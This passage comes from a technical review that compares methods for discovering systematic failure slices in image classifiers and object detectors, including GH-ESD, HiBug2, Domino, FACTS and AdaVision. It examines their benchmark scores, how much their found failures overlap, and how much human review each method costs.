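On segmentation, GH-ESD scored 0.805 and at least partly matched 20 of the 21 slices, missing only surfboards on land. Zhang and colleagues tested no other method on segmentation, so this score cannot be used to rank GH-ESD against other methods.

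These models are detectors, which can be right about some objects in an image and wrong about others, whereas a classifier gives one answer per image. FACTS works on whole images, so Zhang and colleagues adapted it by combining the errors on individual objects into one error rate per image. If a detector finds nine cars in a street and misses a tenth that is half hidden, the image has an error rate of about 10%, and its embedding reflects the whole street. FACTS then has little chance of grouping the missed car with other half-hidden cars. HiBug did not have this problem, because Zhang and colleagues adapted it to tag individual objects.

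Clustering methods can work on objects too. Zhang and colleagues describe VISLIX, which clusters embeddings of image patches around objects and has a language model summarise the errors, but it is not among the four methods they scored. FACTS is therefore the only data-first method in this test, and it was not designed for the task.

The experts may also have unintentionally favoured methods like GH-ESD. They could only list failures that they noticed and could put into words, and GH-ESD also works by putting failures into words. One of its hypotheses, "Vase with no flower or plants inside", is the same as the experts' definition without the final word, "missed", so the two lists may not be completely independent. Even with this matching description, only five of GH-ESD's top ten objects belonged to that slice.

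### What sorting the errors would score

The last step in building GESD made the test easier than real debugging. When a model's error fitted none of the hypotheses, Zhang and colleagues replaced the prediction with the correct answer. As a result, every missed umbrella left in the benchmark is closed, and a method could find this failure by collecting missed umbrellas without recognising that they were closed.

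The published slice sizes allow an estimate of how much this matters. The 21 detection slices fall into 14 combinations of object class and error type, such as missed faces or false trucks. Eleven combinations contain only one slice each, so any ten errors drawn from one of them would be correct. The other three contain a total of ten slices. In each of these three, errors drawn at random would match each slice in proportion to its size, so the slices' expected scores add up to 1.

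Sorting the errors by class and type, then drawing ten at random from each pile, would therefore score

$$\frac{11+3}{21}\approx 0.67$$

if no error belongs to two slices. This is higher than HiBug2's score and only 0.06 below GH-ESD's. The sorting rule is close to the confusion-matrix baseline that beat Domino on correlation slices. An object-level version of Domino could exploit the same shortcut, since Domino clusters partly by true label and prediction. FACTS's 0.28 is thus weak evidence about what clustering could achieve on GESD.

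GH-ESD's result is more impressive where one class has several failures of the same type, because sorting alone cannot separate them. On the ten slices that share a combination, sorting would average 0.30, while GH-ESD averages 0.73. For example, baby faces make up 108 of roughly 4,100 missed faces, yet all ten of GH-ESD's top matches for that slice were correct. For tilted or sideways faces, a slice with 64 members, eight of the top ten were correct.

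GH-ESD also averages 0.73 on the 11 slices that are each the only slice in their combination, where sorting would score 1.0. It ranks objects by how well they fit a phrase, so it gains little from removing other errors. Its score reasonably measures how well it separates these failures, but the benchmark still needs a sorting baseline to help interpret the other scores.

### Newer language models in older methods

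An old method can lose to a new one only because it used a weaker language model. To reduce this problem, Zhang and colleagues reran HiBug and HiBug2 with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than either method originally used. HiBug scores 0.31, the same as in the first version of the paper. HiBug2 scores 0.63 with both GPT and Gemini.

The language model therefore does not seem to limit either method. HiBug2 scores twice as high as HiBug with the same generation of model, so how a method uses the model matters more here. HiBug2 prompts the model about likely difficulties as well as visible properties, compares pairs of images and searches combinations of tags. The scores do not show which of these changes helped most.

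HiBug's score of only 0.31 is more surprising given its published attribute list. The list has 26 attributes, with values such as "dumpster", "trailer", "stroller", "infant", "artistic rendering" and "in vehicle". At least 15 of the 21 detection hypotheses have a close counterpart among these values. Zhang and colleagues produced the list in a conversation with ChatGPT, so they may have steered it towards failures they already knew about, which would have helped HiBug.

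Much of the loss must therefore come after the naming step, so a better language model for writing the list would not fix it. The vision-language model may tag objects wrongly, or a single tag may be too broad. "Infant", for example, covers baby faces that the detectors found as well as those they missed. HiBug's slices are also unranked, which makes it harder to fill the top ten with clear examples.

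FACTS uses no language model, so GPT-5.2 could not improve it. The equivalent upgrade would be to replace CLIP's embedding with a stronger one. A comparison that updates only the language models gives attribute-first methods several years of progress that clustering methods do not get.

### Error rates on six kinds of object

In 2024, Luo and colleagues compared SSD-LLM with Domino and Bias-to-Text on six broad classes, using classifiers trained on ImageNet. They reported the percentage of images that the classifiers got wrong for the topics each method proposed.

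| Class | General prompt | GPT-Suggest | Bias-to-Text | Domino | SSD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 47.82 | 57.55 | 77.62 | 76.26 | 79.31 |
| Bird | 12.11 | 12.87 | 30.04 | 42.26 | 45.67 |
| Car | 43.55 | 43.59 | 58.17 | 54.21 | 60.34 |
| Cat | 14.22 | 12.71 | 36.36 | 33.89 | 32.97 |
| Dog | 10.19 | 16.34 | 19.80 | 24.50 | 26.48 |
| Truck | 12.65 | 28.12 | 33.47 | 29.54 | 39.57 |
| Average | 23.42 | 28.53 | 42.58 | 43.44 | 47.39 |

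SSD-LLM leads Domino by 3.95 points on average, but by only 2.7 points when trucks are excluded. On cats, Domino and Bias-to-Text both do better than SSD-LLM.

Luo and colleagues based their test on *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which describes a tool called AdaVision. A person types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion web images. The person marks which pictures the model being tested gets wrong, and the next search looks for pictures that resemble both the topic and the failures. GPT-3 suggests further topics in response to prompts such as "List some unusual varieties of" the object.

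To compare AdaVision with Domino, Gao and colleagues used each group's name to retrieve new images, labelled the first 50 that fitted the name, and counted the failures. Groups found with AdaVision had two to three times the failure rate of Domino's. People had steered AdaVision's search towards failures, so the result is evidence for combining a person with a language model, not for using a language model alone.

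This protocol has an advantage over measuring errors on the images that a method originally grouped, because it tests whether a description can be used to find more failures. A cluster of mistakes has a high error rate by construction, but if its description is wrong, new images that match the description will probably be easier to classify.

The average error rate does not measure how many different failures a method found. Suppose one method returns five topics that all describe boats in fog, each with an 80% error rate. Another returns five unrelated problems with error rates of 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%. The first method has the higher average, 80% against 50%, but a developer would usually learn more from the second, which found five failures instead of one.

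The test also combines the quality of a group with the quality of its name. Luo and colleagues found that Domino's topics sometimes lost their meaning or left out the class. A developer who looked at the pictures in such a group might still recognise the classifier's failure, but Domino would get no credit for it. SSD-LLM builds its groups from written attributes, so it is much less likely to give a group a poor name.

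Some of the errors also come from the change in images. The classifier's average error rate on these classes was about 6.7% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 23.42% on pictures retrieved with the general prompt. If that prompt retrieves typical pictures of each class, much of the increase is unrelated to any particular slice.

The published table has no error bars, and a four-point lead could be partly due to chance. With 50 images per topic, the difference between two averages near 45% would have a standard error of about 4 points if each class had one topic, and about 2 points if each class had five.

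The GPT-Suggest column may be the most relevant to whether general knowledge can replace clustering. Judging by its name, the language model apparently proposed topics without seeing captions or errors. If so, it is the only column in the table where the topics came from the language model's general knowledge alone, and Domino beat it by almost 15 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because Domino could use the classifier's mistakes to choose its groups. An attribute-first method would use those mistakes too, by testing its proposals on labelled images and discarding the ones on which the classifier did well.

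### Comparing the descriptions

An earlier paper, PRIME, compares its method with Domino on classifiers including one for Living17, a set of 17 kinds of animal drawn from ImageNet. PRIME's tags do not come from a language model, so the comparison tests only the effect of assigning attributes before looking for failures.

Rezaei and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each description fitted its group. They measured the average similarity between the description and the images, and how much that similarity varied within the group. They also checked whether the description fitted images in the group better than other images of the same class:

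$$\text{AUROC}=P\left(\text{sim}(x_{\text{in}},t)>\text{sim}(x_{\text{out}},t)\right)$$

Here $t$ is the description, $x_{\text{in}}$ is a random image from the group, and $x_{\text{out}}$ is a random image from outside it. A description that fits every fox equally well scores 0.5, while one that fits only the foxes in the group scores 1. PRIME did better than Domino on all three measures.

Domino's phrases for foxes included "a photo of the arctic", which could describe a real group, but also "a photo of the titanic sinking". One of its phrases for cats was "a photo of the tehsil leader". Rezaei and colleagues point out that a CLIP-based score should, if anything, have favored Domino, because Domino chooses its phrases by CLIP similarity.

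The average similarity is still biased towards PRIME. PRIME's descriptions include the name of the class, as in "a photo of ape black branch", while Domino subtracts the class before choosing a phrase. Pictures of apes tend to match any phrase containing "ape". The AUROC avoids this problem because the images outside the group belong to the same class.

All three measures have a more basic problem. PRIME groups images by their tags and then uses those tags as the description, so the description will usually fit, whether or not the group is an important failure. Domino forms a group first and then has to find words for it. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods may find different failures and that the scores cover only the descriptions.

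On Living17, PRIME found 132 groups where accuracy was at least 30 points below the class average. On unseen images with the same tags, 86% of these groups still had a drop of at least 25 points. Domino's groups held up less well on new images that CLIP retrieved to match their captions. As in SSD-LLM's test, a poor caption can cause the check to miss a real failure.

Methods that start from errors do not always produce poor descriptions. On CelebA, Failure Directions used a detailed vocabulary that people had prepared for that dataset, and it scored slightly better than PRIME. The classifier was unusual because Rezaei and colleagues had trained it to associate youth with women and age with men. The result still suggests that some of Domino's poor descriptions come from its list of phrases, which a user could replace without changing how the method groups images.

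Chen and colleagues make a similar comparison in the HiBug2 paper, but with a single picture of a van. Domino describes it as "van" or "delivery". HiBug adds that it is white, and HiBug2 adds that it is undamaged and fully visible, in a sharp picture with a cluttered background. HiBug2's description is the most detailed, but Domino's phrases are meant to describe what a group of images has in common, not to list the properties of one image. The example illustrates each method's output, but it doesn't show whether the detector has trouble with vans like this one or test which method finds more failures.

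### Repair with added photographs

HiBug2's repair test is more practical, as it measures which extra training data helps an ordinary model most. Chen and colleagues used HiBug2 to find slices where the model performed poorly, then added training images matching the worst ones. They did the same with HiBug's slices and compared both with adding images chosen at random. Each score is the average of five runs on separate test images.

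| Images added | Image classification, accuracy | Pose estimation, average precision | Object detection, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
| Random | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.655 |
| From HiBug's slices | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.673 |
| From HiBug2's slices | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.683 |

The classifier is the ResNet18 that distinguishes five kinds of bear. Adding about 500 random images produced 63% of the improvement that HiBug2 achieved, so most of the benefit here came from having more data. HiBug2's advantage over HiBug was only 0.007, and the table gives no measure of variation between runs.

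Choosing the right images mattered much more for object detection, where randomly chosen images produced about an eighth of HiBug2's improvement. In pose estimation, which locates a person's joints, HiBug barely beat random choice. HiBug2 may have helped more because its attributes included crossed arms and hidden limbs, while HiBug's included eye colour and skin tone.

This repair test included no clustering method, so it cannot show whether HiBug2 chooses data better than clustering does. Chen and colleagues say that differences in workflow make it hard to establish suitable baselines. The differences do make a comparison harder, but a user could still embed the new images, choose those closest to Domino's worst clusters and retrain in the same way. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they used Domino's slices to repair classifiers on Waterbirds and CelebA.

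### Failures, tasks or metrics

The ranking looks different on natural failures. On known failures, Domino had a higher Precision@10 than HiBug2 in most of the pairings that Konforti and colleagues tested. In the comparisons on ordinary models, the method that starts from attributes or captions nearly always comes first, but the winning method's developers ran each of these comparisons, whereas Konforti and colleagues were promoting a third approach.

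The change is partly due to different metrics. SSD-LLM's test measures how severe the failures are, and PRIME's measures how well words match images. Neither measures how many failures a method recovered, so neither can show that a ranking based on Precision@10 is wrong. HiBug2's repair results include no score for clustering, so they can't be used to rank the two approaches.

GESD is the exception because it uses Precision@10. GH-ESD led FACTS by 0.45 on GESD, but by only 0.06 to 0.08 on NICO++. The metric is the same on both, so the wider gap on GESD must come mainly from the task or the failures.

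The difference in task probably explains much of the gap between GH-ESD and FACTS. When Zhang and colleagues applied GH-ESD to whole images instead of individual objects, its score on partly hidden faces fell from 0.80 to 0.60. That is only one slice, but a drop of this size across the benchmark would explain almost half of the gap. Running FACTS on a cropped picture of each object would test this directly.

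NICO++ and GESD also contain different kinds of failure. NICO++ contains links between a class and its surroundings, which FACTS looks for. Many GESD slices involve blur, unusual angles or partly visible objects. On this kind of failure, FACTS scored 0.16, HiBug 0.19 and GH-ESD 0.76. FACTS would probably do badly on some of these slices even if it worked on individual objects.

Chen and colleagues found that the worst tenth of HiBug2's slices for each model overlapped by 86% among four object detectors, but by only 31% among three classifiers. They infer that detectors mostly share difficulties built into the task, while classifiers' failures depend more on their training data. If that is right, a language model's general knowledge should be more useful for predicting how a detector will fail than how a particular classifier will.

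The choice of models in that comparison may exaggerate the contrast. One classifier was a ResNet18 trained on a few thousand bear pictures, and the other two were CLIP and BLIP, which had no specific training for the task, whereas three of the four detectors had been pretrained on COCO. Classifiers with more similar training might share more of their failures.

Still, the other results also give a reason not to assume that the ranking on GESD would hold for image classifiers. On GESD, hypotheses from general knowledge alone reached 0.62, close to HiBug2's score. On the ImageNet classifiers, topics that apparently came from general knowledge alone had much lower error rates than Domino's. The metrics differ, so the two results are not directly comparable.

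## Whether the two approaches find the same failures

Average scores cannot show whether the two approaches find the same failures. On the ordinary MNIST-Sum network, Domino's Precision@10 averaged 0.44 over two planted failures, and HiBug2's averaged 0.55. If each method did well on a different failure, a user who ran both could reach an average of about 0.94. If each method scored the same on both failures, adding Domino would not improve on HiBug2's 0.55.

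### Matching by images and by description

The usual way to compare two slices is intersection over union (IoU, or Jaccard similarity), the number of images in both slices divided by the number in at least one. For example:

- A clustering method returns a slice of 40 images.
- An attribute method returns a slice of 60.
- The slices share 20 images, so together they cover 40 + 60 − 20 = 80.
- The IoU is 20/80 = 0.25.

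Intersection over union (IoU) is low whenever two slices differ greatly in size. A slice of 40 images that lies entirely inside one of 400 has an IoU of 0.1 with it, so a comparison should also report the fraction of the smaller slice that lies inside the larger.

The measured overlap between the two approaches depends on which images are counted, because some clustering methods group only errors, while a tag also covers images that the classifier got right. If a classifier misses 20 of 100 white bears, such a clustering method could return exactly those 20, while a tag for white bears returns all 100. The intersection over union (IoU) is then 0.2, although both methods have found the same failure. Counting only misclassified images raises it to 1.

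Two methods can produce the same slice name even when it does not describe a real weakness, so descriptions need a separate check. A name can cover many images that the model classifies correctly, as in the earlier example of zebras with people, and *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) notes that this happens often.

Different groups can also end up with similar names. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) clustered pictures of military vehicles and had a vision-language model describe each cluster in five words. Some descriptions overlapped, even though the clustering algorithm puts each image in at most one cluster. People are not entirely reliable judges either. In pilot studies for *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), users who saw the same information reached different conclusions about the model.

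No published study appears to have run a clustering method and a language-model method on the same classifier and counted how many known failures both found, how many only one found and how many neither found. This comparison would require a list of known failures and rules for deciding when a cluster or a proposed attribute matches one of them. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà et al., 2025) describes a good candidate for the language-model method. The method needs only a written description of the task and no labelled data, so the classifier's errors on labelled images could not influence its proposals.

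Zhang and colleagues provide enough information for a partial table, but for two language-based methods. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether each found slice was related in meaning to any of the 21 detection failures in GESD. GH-ESD matched 90% of the failures and HiBug2 matched 71%, which is 19 and 15 of the 21. Those totals leave little room for the overlap to vary:

| Found by | Number of failures |
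|---|---|
| Both methods | 13 to 15 |
| GH-ESD only | 4 to 6 |
| HiBug2 only | 0 to 2 |
| Neither | 0 to 2 |

Judging by their descriptions, the two methods mostly found the same failures. But the matching was loose, and HiBug2 had 3,666 slices that could provide a match.

### Clusters against a fixed list of attributes

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on clustering in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They tested whether an image classifier trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, would label the faces in CelebA as "person". It labeled 94.44% of the 202,599 images correctly and missed about 11,300. Its most common wrong labels included "artifact" and "pompadour".

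People, not a language model, chose the nine dimensions for the search, such as age, beard and hat. Each has two values, so there are 162 candidate slices, made up of 18 single values and 144 pairs. Gannamaneni and colleagues ranked these slices using CelebA's human labels and called the result the oracle, meaning the ranking a search would produce with perfect tags.

The oracle's top five slices all contain people in hats: women, people without beards, young people, people without goatees and people who are not bald. These are in effect five descriptions of the same failure. The table compares the five with the top slice from each of three clustering methods. Of the three methods, only Failure Directions uses a support vector machine (SVM), a type of linear classifier.

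| Method | Images in top slice | Error rate | IoU with the oracle's five slices | Share of all missed faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 61.8% | 0.13 to 0.24 | 64% |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 91.8% | 0.31 to 0.32 | 33% |
| Failure Directions | 2,642 | 43.0% | 0.11 to 0.16 | 24% |

Gannamaneni and colleagues call these overlaps quite low and suggest that the clustering methods may be finding weaknesses outside the chosen dimensions. They also doubt that Domino's slice is useful, because a single concept is unlikely to explain 64% of the missed faces.

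For Spotlight, the low IoU is misleading. Even two of the oracle's own slices, women in hats and non-bald people in hats, can have an IoU of at most 0.30, because one has 2,947 images and the other 9,795. Spotlight's slice has an IoU of 0.31 with the larger of these. With $J$ as the IoU, the number of shared images is

$$|A\cap B|=\frac{J\,(|A|+|B|)}{1+J}=\frac{0.31\times(4{,}050+9{,}795)}{1.31}\approx 3{,}276$$

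About 81% of Spotlight's slice therefore lies inside the hat slice. Only about 330 images in Spotlight's slice were correctly classified, so nearly all the shared images must be missed faces. The IoU for missed faces alone is between 0.56 and 0.71. Spotlight had mostly found the hat failure, but it gives the user no description that identifies it.

Domino's result better fits the suggestion that some weaknesses lie outside the list. By the same formula, its top slice shares about 4,165 images with the non-bald hat slice but contains about 7,250 missed faces, so at least 3,000 of those faces lie outside the hat slice. They may have nothing in common. Domino's phrases for its slice include "a photo of the vocalist person" and "a band photo of a person", which Gannamaneni and colleagues consider too generic to help. But the phrases may be a clue, since a microphone or guitar could plausibly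 lead the classifier to answer "artifact", and none of the nine dimensions covers such objects.

Domino's fifth slice is a clearer example. Its phrases include references to tennis, and Gannamaneni and colleagues agree that the images seem to show athletes. The classifier missed 17.6% of these faces, about three times its average error rate. The oracle could not have described this group because sport was not one of its dimensions. But some of the athletes may be wearing caps, so this slice may partly repeat the hat failure.

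Failure Directions matches the oracle with its phrase "a photo of a person wearing a hat", but its slice shares few images with the oracle's hat slices, with an IoU of at most 0.16. The published numbers suggest that this method was scored on only about half of the dataset, because its slice contains about 1,135 missed faces, which would be 10% of the full total, not 24%. If the oracle's slices still covered the whole dataset, the IoU would understate the agreement.

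### The same tag can select different images

Tagging errors can also reduce the overlap. When Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP to tag faces, it tagged 7,393 images as showing a woman in a hat, compared with 2,947 in the human labels. The two resulting slices have the same description but an IoU of at most 0.40. The error rate was 38% on the CLIP-tagged slice and 69% on the human-labeled one.

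Their method tries to correct the error rate for mistakes in tagging. Let $p_C$ be the share of tagged images that really have the attribute, and $p_{\neg C}$ the share of untagged images that really lack it. With $e_C$ and $e_{\neg C}$ as the classifier's error rates on tagged and untagged images, the estimated error rate for images that have the attribute is

$$e_S=\frac{e_C\,p_{\neg C}-e_{\neg C}\,(1-p_C)}{p_C+p_{\neg C}-1}$$

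Suppose the tag "hat" is right for 60% of the images that receive it, and "no hat" is right for 99%. If the classifier misses 33% of the images tagged "hat" and 4% of those tagged "no hat", the corrected error rate for people in hats is about 53%. The correction assumes that the classifier does equally well on people whose hats CLIP tagged correctly and people whose hats it missed. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this does not always hold.

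Combining the corrected and uncorrected rankings put the oracle's top six slices among the method's top seven. This close agreement is less surprising given that both searches rank the same 162 candidates. The correction changes only the estimated error rates and slice sizes. It cannot identify which images have the wrong tag, so it does not improve the overlap in images.

A language model might have written a better or worse list than these nine dimensions, which omit hats and hairstyle. It would probably include hats if asked about portraits. "Pompadour" was one of the classifier's most common wrong answers, so anyone who looked at those answers before writing the list would have had a reason to add hairstyle, which is an argument for mixed methods.

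### General knowledge against captions

GH-ESD's ablation is the only one of these experiments that allows an estimate of what each source of hypotheses adds. If the combined run simply keeps the better match for each failure, the three Precision@10 scores (0.62 for general knowledge, 0.21 for captions and 0.73 for both) are enough to calculate the overlap. For any one failure, the better score plus the worse score equals the sum of the two. The worse score therefore averages 0.62 + 0.21 − 0.73 = 0.10, which is the credit that both sources earn. The rest follows by subtraction:

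| Source of the credit | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| Both sources | 0.10 |
| General knowledge only | 0.52 |
| Captions only | 0.11 |
| Neither | 0.27 |

GH-ESD's combined score of 0.73 falls by 0.11 without the captions and by 0.52 without general knowledge. About half of what the captions find is not found through general knowledge. The two sources' shared contribution is 0.10, or 14% of the combined score. Zhang and colleagues report the same percentage for the overlap between patterns from the two sources, so they may have calculated it this way.

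This is still not an overlap between clustering and language-model proposals, because a language model's attributes guide the captions and no step groups the detector's errors. A clustering method might add more than the captions do, because it does not depend on those attributes, or less, if its groups are hard to match to the experts' definitions.

### One slice, several explanations

Two methods can explain the same set of images differently. Konforti and colleagues had Bias-to-Text and Domino describe slices that CB-SLICE had already formed, so the methods could differ only in their explanations. One slice contained landbirds that the network mistook for waterbirds. Bias-to-Text and Domino highlighted the background, with words such as "beach" and "ocean". CB-SLICE's keywords included "medium size" and "no black bill", a combination that the network predicted but that is unlikely for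 a landbird.

Both explanations could be correct, since the birds may well be on a beach and the network may also have misestimated their size. The first explanation describes the pictures, and the second describes a step in how the network classified them. Matching slices only by their wording would count this as two failures.

The CelebA slice that Bias-to-Text labelled "native" and Domino labelled "man" is harder to reconcile, since it consists of women. Domino's label may come from how the method works. With only two classes, the misclassified women are the ones the network classified as men. Domino subtracts the average embedding of the class, so what remains may point towards men. Konforti and colleagues also wrote Domino's phrases for CelebA in male and female versions, which made a word like "man" more likely. If so, Domino's label reflects how these women differ from the average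 woman in CLIP's embedding, without identifying the feature that caused the errors. This explanation does not apply to "native", and Konforti and colleagues warn that a wrong explanation of that kind could mislead anyone trying to repair the model.

These examples were chosen to illustrate CB-SLICE's advantages, so they don't show how often the explanations disagree. Konforti and colleagues used only inspection to assess slices that matched no listed failure. They ran Domino and HiBug2 on the same networks, but did not count how many of these new failures those methods also found.

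### Overlap between models

The overlaps that Chen and colleagues report for HiBug2 measure whether different models have the same weaknesses. Besides the 86% for object detectors and 31% for classifiers mentioned earlier, they found an overlap of 73% among four pose-estimation models. HiBug2 found all the slices, so these figures are not evidence that HiBug2 and a clustering method would agree about any one model.

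Matching is also much easier here because the models for each task share one set of tagged images, so the same combination of tags always selects the same pictures. The pose models are the tiny, small, medium and large versions of one design, which probably makes their failures more alike.

The 31% matters when comparing methods. If one team runs Domino on its own classifier and another runs HiBug2 on a different one, the two lists of failures could differ greatly even if the methods are equally good at finding them. A low overlap can show that the methods differ only if both ran on the same trained classifier and the same images.

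## What each approach costs in human review

A person has to review a list of suspected failures before it is useful. If a method returns an unnamed cluster, the reviewer must first work out what its images have in common. Once there is a description, the reviewer has to check that the model really does badly on other images that fit it, and discard entries that are chance patterns or repeats. Clustering methods leave more of the naming to people, while some attribute-first methods return lists too long for anyone to read.

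### Naming a cluster

The best measurement of how much effort naming takes comes from *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). In its experiment, 15 computer science students with some training in machine learning looked at groups of images and wrote down where they thought a model was failing. The model was a ResNet-18 that recognised objects in everyday photographs, and nobody had planted any failures in it.

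The researchers ran Domino and PlaneSpot on five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and kept the top four slices for each. As a baseline, they also made groups by drawing missed objects at random. Each student saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing which method had produced them. The screen showed the top 20 images for each group.

To test the resulting 180 hypotheses, the researchers gathered images that fitted each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical images of the object.

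| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images, out of 20, that fitted the student's description |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. The percentages also leave out 44 hypotheses for which the researchers found fewer than 15 matching images. Some of those were probably badly worded, but others may have described rare failures, the kind these methods are meant to find.

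The students found Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups equally coherent, but Domino's led to correct hypotheses much more often. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the two methods. A reviewer who finds a group easy to describe therefore has no extra reason to believe the description is correct.

The students also often disagreed. Three of them saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, while they gave three different descriptions for 30%. A team could treat the different descriptions as separate hypotheses and test them all, but that would take several readers and several checks per slice.

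The students reported spending 30 to 55 minutes on the study, including the instructions, or about 2.5 to 4.6 minutes per group. Dividing by the share of hypotheses that were correct gives roughly 3.4 to 6.3 minutes per correct hypothesis with Domino, 5.1 to 9.4 with PlaneSpot and 7.1 to 13.1 with random errors. This assumes that every group took equally long. The students found random errors harder to describe, so Domino may have saved more time than estimated here.

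### Checking a stated hypothesis

Those prices do not include the checking, which the researchers did themselves. They used CLIP to rank images by similarity to each description, then labelled up to 40 that fitted it. Each of the 136 hypotheses they kept had 15 to 40 matching images, or 2,040 to 5,440 in total, plus the ones they looked at and rejected. They did not report how long this took. At five seconds an image, labelling the matching images for one hypothesis would take about one to three minutes, so checking a hypothesis could cost nearly as much as forming it.

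When its tags are accurate, an attribute-first method saves reviewers much of the work of checking a description because it has already collected every validation image that fits, whereas reviewers who start from a cluster have to collect those images first.

Several students said they wanted to see more than the top 20 images, and one wanted to retrieve others to test a description. AdaVision, which Gao and colleagues introduced the year before, is built around this kind of checking. In their study, 40 people with graduate-level training or equivalent coursework tested strong vision models in two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes. They used the full tool in one round and, in the other, a plain CLIP search without GPT-3's topic suggestions, automatic pass-or-fail predictions or retrieval based on earlier failures.

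People found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with the plain version. They also found the work easier, rating its difficulty 3.05 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.10 for the plain version. Because the plain version lacked three features, the study does not show how much the language model contributed. In a separate test with 12 fixed topics, retrieval based on earlier failures found more errors than searching by topic name alone, so at least part of the gain probably did not come from GPT-3.

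Even with the full AdaVision tool, only 12 of the 40 people found two or more bugs (topics on which the model failed unusually often), compared with one person in the plain round. Most people therefore spent a whole round with the full tool finding one bug or none. A correct hypothesis took only three to six minutes with Domino, but the AdaVision users were testing much stronger models and had already seen the model fail on several images by the time they reported a bug.

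The comparison with Domino was a separate experiment on six ImageNet classes, including bananas and brooms. The table gives failure rates on new images that matched each method's topics. The two versions of Domino differ in how they write captions.

| Source of the topics | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" the object | 1.33% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.44% |
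| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| AdaVision | 28.47% | 56.93% |

These numbers probably overstate AdaVision's advantage. For two of the six classes, one of the researchers ran the AdaVision session instead of a study participant. Domino also had to form five topics per class from very few errors. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and ViT-H/14 got 11.47% of them wrong on average, which is fewer than six errors per class.

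The table also makes Domino look better than it should, because it leaves out captions that made no sense or did not mention the object. These made up 61.6% of the captions from templates and 33.3% of those from the captioning model. One caption for lemons described three oranges and an apple. Someone had to read these captions to discard them, so automatic naming replaced one human task with another. The students in the other study did better with Domino's pictures than these captions would suggest, although the models and images were different.

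The time users spent with AdaVision helped improve the classifier on the topics they found. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images from those topics, and accuracy on other images from the same topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Fine-tuning on 600 ordinary pictures of the six objects instead raised it to 82.5%, so about half of the improvement didn't require searching for failures.

### When a language model names the clusters

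The captions in the AdaVision comparison came from tools that are now several years old. A more recent system, *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), has a language model explain the clusters and lets people correct it. Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance and automated driving tried it. After a ten-minute tutorial, each spent 30 minutes examining two object detectors while thinking aloud.

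VISLIX groups a detector's false and missed detections into slices, then writes an explanation and three keywords for each slice. It returned 7 slices for a dog detector, 13 for cars, 15 for chairs and 24 for people. The three experts who examined cars and people had half an hour for 37 slices, or about 49 seconds per slice, but they could sort the list and skim the keywords instead of reading every slice.

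The experts mostly liked the tool, but two said its explanations could be superficial. Some explanations were also wrong. The tool attributed one group of errors to the detector mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when more likely they were covering part of the dog. An engineer who believed this explanation would collect pictures of empty sofas instead of half-hidden dogs. Users still have to look at the images to catch such mistakes, although correcting an explanation is probably quicker than writing one.

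VISLIX used GPT-3.5 and LLaVA, an early vision-language model, so current models may explain clusters better. The study cannot show how much time the explanations saved, because it did not compare VISLIX with another tool and Yan and colleagues did not count how many of the experts' conclusions were correct.

One expert's test of a hypothesis about snow illustrates how easily a check can go wrong. The expert searched for cars in snowy weather and saved a slice with five false detections and eight missed cars. VISLIX reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies that the slice contained only three correct detections:

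$$\frac{3}{3+5}\approx 0.38\qquad\frac{3}{3+8}\approx 0.27$$

The search covered only the detector's errors. VISLIX then added correct detections that were close enough to those errors in embedding space. If the detector had correctly found a hundred other cars in snow that looked somewhat different, they would not have been counted. A fair test would start from all the snowy pictures, whether or not the detector got them right.

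### How much there is to read

In the comparison by Konforti and colleagues, the clustering methods returned 2 to 14 slices for each ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues report far longer lists for HiBug2, even though they counted only combinations of three attributes.

| Method and model | Slices | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering methods, ordinary classifiers | 2 to 14 | 2 to 14 minutes |
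| HiBug2, BLIP on bears | 384 | 6.4 hours |
| HiBug2, CLIP on bears | 499 | 8.3 hours |
| HiBug2, ResNet18 on bears | 1,086 | 18.1 hours |
| HiBug2, smallest pose model | 11,357 | 189 hours |

A minute may be enough to review a HiBug2 slice, which comes with its tags. Unnamed clusters take longer, judging by the students' pace of 2.5 to 4.6 minutes each, and reviewing 14 of them would take 35 to 64 minutes.

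The settings also exaggerate the difference. Konforti and colleagues allowed at most 20 clusters, and three of their four tasks had only two classes. At its original setting of 36 slices per class, FACTS would return 180 slices for the five kinds of bear. Naming those at the students' pace would take 7.5 to 14 hours, about as long as reading one of HiBug2's lists for the same task. Clustering is quick to review only if the user accepts a few clusters, and fewer clusters are more likely to mix several failures together.

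Someone who only wants to retrain the model can skip this reading. HiBug2 can rank its slices and select matching training images automatically, which is how the repair results reported earlier were produced. The reading time matters when a person has to understand the failures, for example to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Ranking the list

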